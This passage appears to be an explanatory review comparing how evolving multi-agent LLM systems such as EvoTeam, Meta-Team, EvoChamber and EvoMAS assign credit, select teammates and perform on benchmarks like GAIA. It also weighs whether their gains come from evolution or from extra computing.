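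Cao and colleagues compared EvoTeam with Meta-Team, another evolving system, on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The systems evolved on 20 questions and then answered 100 others three times each, with no further changes. In a second test, the systems evolved on a mixture of tasks from four benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GAIA.

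| System | Evolved on GAIA alone | Evolved on the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| EvoTeam | 78 | 77 |
| Meta-Team | 73 | 67 |
| Team without evolution | 72 | – |
| Single agent | 64 | – |

The lead of 78 to 73 is weak evidence. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026), who introduced Meta-Team in *Evolve as a Team*, used the same 100 questions with a different language model and found that Meta-Team's lead of 6.3 points over another evolving system was not statistically significant. EvoTeam and Meta-Team also had almost equal average scores, 58.9 and 58.3, when they evolved separately for each of six sets of tasks, and Meta-Team did better on two of the six.

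The results for the mixture are more convincing. EvoTeam led on all six sets, averaging 59.6 to Meta-Team's 55.6, mainly because Meta-Team did worse than when it evolved for each set separately. Cao and colleagues think Meta-Team does worse because it applies the same guidance to very different tasks. In one example, Meta-Team failed to send the right emails to a list of students. It then replaced the 45, 43 and 31 notes it had accumulated on three agents with a single new note on each. After the same task, EvoTeam added one rule for the team involved and left the 198 rules of its other six teams unchanged.

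Removing the teams' rules lowered EvoTeam's score on GAIA from 77 to 67, and removing the reusable teams as well lowered it to 61. This last version kept its evolved individual skills but scored lower than a team that had never evolved, which scored 72. The two results come from different tests, so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests that better individual skills did not explain EvoTeam's success on GAIA. The rules mattered less for coding tasks, and on one set of them the system did slightly better without the rules.

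### How Meta-Team traces a failure

Meta-Team also gets one result for the whole team, but its agents question one another about what went wrong. Hao and colleagues describe a task in which the team had to find which book on a list someone had read most slowly, in words per day. One agent calculated the number of days from the dates in a file, another searched the web for word counts, and a planner ranked the books. For some books, the searcher found only estimates and did not mention this. The estimate for the right book was too high, so the team chose a different book.

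Each agent's own record looked reasonable. After the system told the team the correct answer, the planner asked the searcher about the suspiciously high word count, and the searcher confirmed that it was an estimate. The team then adopted a rule that figures from the web must come with their source and a confidence level.

This mistake could not have been identified using the difference evaluation D. The team scored zero and would still have scored zero without the searcher or any other single member, so D is zero for every member. The agents' discussion gave a more useful explanation, although it relied on knowing the correct answer.

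Hao and colleagues tested this approach on 220 records of failures for which the responsible agent and step were known. On short records, one language model that read everything did better than separate models that each read one agent's part, but the separate models did better on records longer than 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Models that read separate parts and then exchanged findings did best in both cases.

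The same approach also produced better teams. The original team solved 40.8% of repair tasks on Ansible, a large software project. Evolution raised this to 44.5% when a separate model analysed each agent's record, 49.8% when one model read everything and 53.9% when the agents exchanged findings. All three versions used the team's result, so the differences between them are good evidence that the method of assigning credit matters.

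### One reward for three agents

EvoChamber, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *EVOCHAMBER*, introduced, makes more use of numerical scores. It starts with 20 identical agents and picks three for each task. Each agent has a competence score q for each type of task, which starts at 0.5. After a task, all three members receive the team's reward r, between 0 and 1, and the program updates their scores:

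q ← 0.7q + 0.3r

If the team succeeds and r is 1, each member's score rises from 0.5 to 0.65, even if one of them contributed nothing. Changing partners reduces this problem over time. Zhang and colleagues leave credit based on each member's role to future work.

The system changes at three levels:

- **Agent:** Each member writes down lessons from the task and can retrieve them later.
- **Team:** The program records how well each pair of agents has done together. The team's leader also uses past results to choose whether the members should vote, debate, criticise a draft or divide up the task.
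- **Population:** When a team fails or its members disagree, they discuss what happened, and the program gives the resulting lessons to agents with below-median competence on that type of task. Every ten tasks, it can also copy strong agents, merge similar ones, remove weak ones and create new ones.

The last of these steps includes selection in the evolutionary sense. It acts on individual agents, using scores that they earned in teams.

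### Why not pick the three strongest agents?

EvoChamber picks an anchor, a complement and a scout. The anchor is the agent with the highest competence score for the type of task, and it leads the team. The complement is the remaining agent with the highest value of:

q + 0.3 × past success with the anchor + 0.5 × (1 − similarity to the anchor)

Similarity measures how closely two agents' competence scores match across task types. Suppose two agents each have a past success of 0.6 with the anchor. One has a competence of 0.85 and a similarity of 0.95, so its total is 0.85 + 0.18 + 0.025 = 1.055. The other has a competence of 0.7 and a similarity of 0.4, so its total is 0.7 + 0.18 + 0.3 = 1.18, and the program picks it.

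The scout is the remaining agent with the highest value of:

0.3 / (1 + n) + 0.5 × (1 − average similarity to the other two)

Here n is the number of tasks of this type that the agent has already tried. The formula does not include competence, so an inexperienced agent can get a place before it has shown any ability.

Zhang and colleagues argue that always choosing the three strongest agents would destroy useful variety, because those agents would get all the experience and the others would never have a chance to improve. For example, all 20 agents start with a score of 0.5. If the first three chosen succeed, their scores rise to 0.65 and the program picks them again, while the other 17 stay at 0.5.

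This depends on how often the team succeeds. If the first three agents succeed once and then fail with a reward of zero, their scores fall to 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.455, and untested agents replace them. The same three agents would therefore keep their places on easy tasks, but others would get a turn on hard tasks even without a scout. The argument is weakest for hard tasks, although EvoChamber's improvement over other methods was largest there.

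When Zhang and colleagues replaced their selection rule with random teams, accuracy on 600 varied tasks fell from 87.1% to 84.7%, which shows a small benefit from choosing suitable agents. They did not test teams of the three strongest agents, and random teams give every agent a chance to gain experience, so the result doesn't show whether choosing the strongest would harm variety. In another experiment, starting with three agents instead of 20 reduced accuracy on hard mathematics problems from 63.9% to 62.8%, so a large and varied initial pool was evidently not essential. With three places per team, those three agents initially formed the only possible team, although the pool later grew to eight.

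Sharing lessons between agents mattered more. Without it, accuracy on the 600 tasks fell to 76.3%, below the single agent's average of about 82%, so the rest of the system seems to have lowered accuracy somewhat on its own. In a smaller test with 30 mathematics problems, EvoChamber without sharing matched a single agent, and sharing helped it solve two more problems.

### Whole teams as candidates

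*EvoMAS* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to an ordinary evolutionary algorithm. A candidate is the complete design of a team: each agent's language model, instructions and tools, and the connections between agents. For each task, the program takes k designs from a pool that initially contains teams designed by people. It runs them, creates n more by mutation and crossover, and keeps the design with the highest score.

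A mutation changes only one kind of component, such as the instructions or the connections, which makes credit easier to assign. In crossover, the new team takes all its connections from one parent but can combine the agents' other features from both parents. A language model chooses these changes after reading what the teams did.

The score belongs to the whole team:

R = judge's mark − β × (tokens + 1,000 × seconds)

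The judge is another language model, and β sets how much token use and running time lower a team's score. Suppose β is one millionth. A team with a mark of 0.80 that uses 50,000 tokens and takes 60 seconds scores 0.80 − 0.11 = 0.69. A team with a mark of 0.75 that uses 20,000 tokens and takes 20 seconds scores 0.75 − 0.04 = 0.71, so the program ranks it higher. The judge does not have the correct answer, so selection can favour a team whose work only looks correct.

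EvoMAS scored 58.7% on BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, compared with 48.2% for EvoAgent, a method that evolves individual agents. EvoMAS could also choose a different language model for each agent, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of scoring teams rather than individuals. When all its agents used the same model, its best result was 52.8%.

EvoMAS also gets several attempts at each task. Hu and colleagues report that it beat the other methods even without reusing teams or lessons from earlier tasks. Running k + n unevolved teams and letting the same judge choose among them would show how much of the gain comes from evolution rather than the extra attempts.

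### Variants of a single agent

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) evolves a single coding agent through an archive of variants. At each step, the system picks one agent, which uses a record of its own failures to modify its code. The system then tests the new variant on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it works. Each variant is scored individually because it has no teammates.

Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, changed this method so that two parents share their records before each produces a variant. They describe the group as the unit of evolution, but their program still ranks parents individually:

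score = share of tasks solved × √novelty

Novelty measures how much the set of tasks an agent solves differs from those of the most similar agents in the archive. An agent that solves 60% of the tasks with a novelty of 0.25 scores 0.30, and one that solves 50% with a novelty of 0.49 ranks higher, with a score of 0.35. The program tests each new agent alone, and the main result is the performance of the best one. The agents share information as they search, like particles in a swarm, and the program never computes a score for the group.

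Sharing records seems to have helped the search. Weng and colleagues compared the group method with their version of the Darwin Gödel Machine on software repairs. Both methods produced the same number of agents, at a similar cost of about $13,000 per run. The group method's best agent solved 71.0% of the tasks and combined eight of nine useful tools that had appeared during the search. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent solved 56.7% and had five of the tools.

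The exact size of the lead on software repairs is uncertain because the two scores may come from different sets of tasks. The program tested most agents on 60 tasks and only the best on the full 500. A score of 56.7% is possible on 60 tasks (34 solved) but not on 500, while 71.0% is possible on 500 (355 solved) but not on 60. On a second coding benchmark, where this problem does not arise, the group method led by 88.3% to 68.3%.

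### Better teams or more computing?

A team can do better than a single agent simply because it uses more computing. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares single agents with five kinds of team, each with the same number of tokens for reasoning. On two sets of questions and with three families of language model, the single agents did at least as well as the teams, unless they had too much trouble using the information in their context.

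Hao and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that evolution can improve results more than extra attempts can. Before evolution, their teams did worse than a single agent on six of nine sets of tasks and averaged 56.1, compared with 56.8 for the single agent. Evolving them with Meta-Team raised their average to 62.7. Combining five attempts by a single agent gave 55.9, so extra attempts used in this way did not help. When the researchers repeated the whole evolution three times on the Ansible tasks, Meta-Team averaged 53.1%, compared with 42.7% for the original team, and the results varied little between runs.

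Evolving Meta-Team on all nine sets cost $348, compared with $268 and $216 for two rival methods, so the main comparison did not equalise evolution costs. But when Hao and colleagues cut every method's evolution budget to a third and gave them all the same limits on each test task, Meta-Team still did best on all four benchmarks they tried. Cao and colleagues later found that EvoTeam scored higher than Meta-Team and cost less per task on the two sets they compared after evolution on the mixture.

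EvoChamber costs about 3.6 times as much to run as a single agent. Zhang and colleagues compared it with a majority vote among five answers, which costs more than EvoChamber. On hard mathematics, EvoChamber scored 63.9% and the vote scored 39.0%. But a majority vote is a weak comparison for hard problems. If each answer has a 20% chance of being right, a majority of five is right only 5.8% of the time, although at least one answer is right 67% of the time. The researchers also did not compare EvoChamber with a single agent that kept lessons from all the earlier tasks, so it is unclear how much of the gain required a team.

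None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a joint score. EvoTeam, Meta-Team and EvoChamber all use the team's result, and their comparisons remove or change other parts of the system. A direct test would keep the agents, records and computing budget the same and change only whether each agent received its own score or the team's.

Systems with similar success rates can also differ greatly in efficiency. *SEA-Eval* reports that two systems for running single agents succeeded about equally often, but one used up to 31.2 times as many tokens as the other on the same task. When they repeated a task, the more efficient system cut its token use by about 68%, while the other barely improved. Measuring token use over repeated tasks would also help show whether an evolving team is learning to work together or just using more tokens on each task.

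### New models, tasks and partners

Cao and colleagues tested whether teams that evolved with one language model still worked with another. The table shows the results on GAIA.

| Model used for evolution | Model used for the test | Team without evolution | EvoTeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-5.6-Luna | 72 | 78 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GPT-5.6-Luna | 72 | 77 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 58 | 80 |
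| GPT-5.6-Luna | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 58 | 76 |

Most of the benefit remained after the change of model, which makes sense because the evolved rules and skills are text that either model can use. On two sets of coding tasks, the gains after a change of model were smaller, between 2 and 5 points. Weng and colleagues' best single agent also did better than the original agent when they gave it other models.

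Results on new tasks are mixed. After evolving on Python tasks, Meta-Team beat both a single agent and its original team on tasks in C, C++ and Java. But Cao and colleagues found that evolving Meta-Team on one kind of task first could make it worse at another, even after it evolved further on the second kind. For example, one rule required an agent that read files to report its findings so that the planner could finish. This was useful for answering questions, but on a coding task it could end the work before any agent had written or tested the code.

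There is much less evidence on how well evolved agents work with new partners. In EvoTeam and EvoChamber, agents can work with different teammates as they evolve, but those teammates come from the same pool and have often learned from related experience. The tests with new models and programming languages kept each evolved system intact. Hao and colleagues reduced an evolved team from six agents to two, but those two had evolved together. The change lowered the team's success rate by 3.6 points and its cost by roughly a quarter. Swapping members between teams from separate runs would be a better test of whether an agent has learned to cooperate in general or only with the partners it knows.
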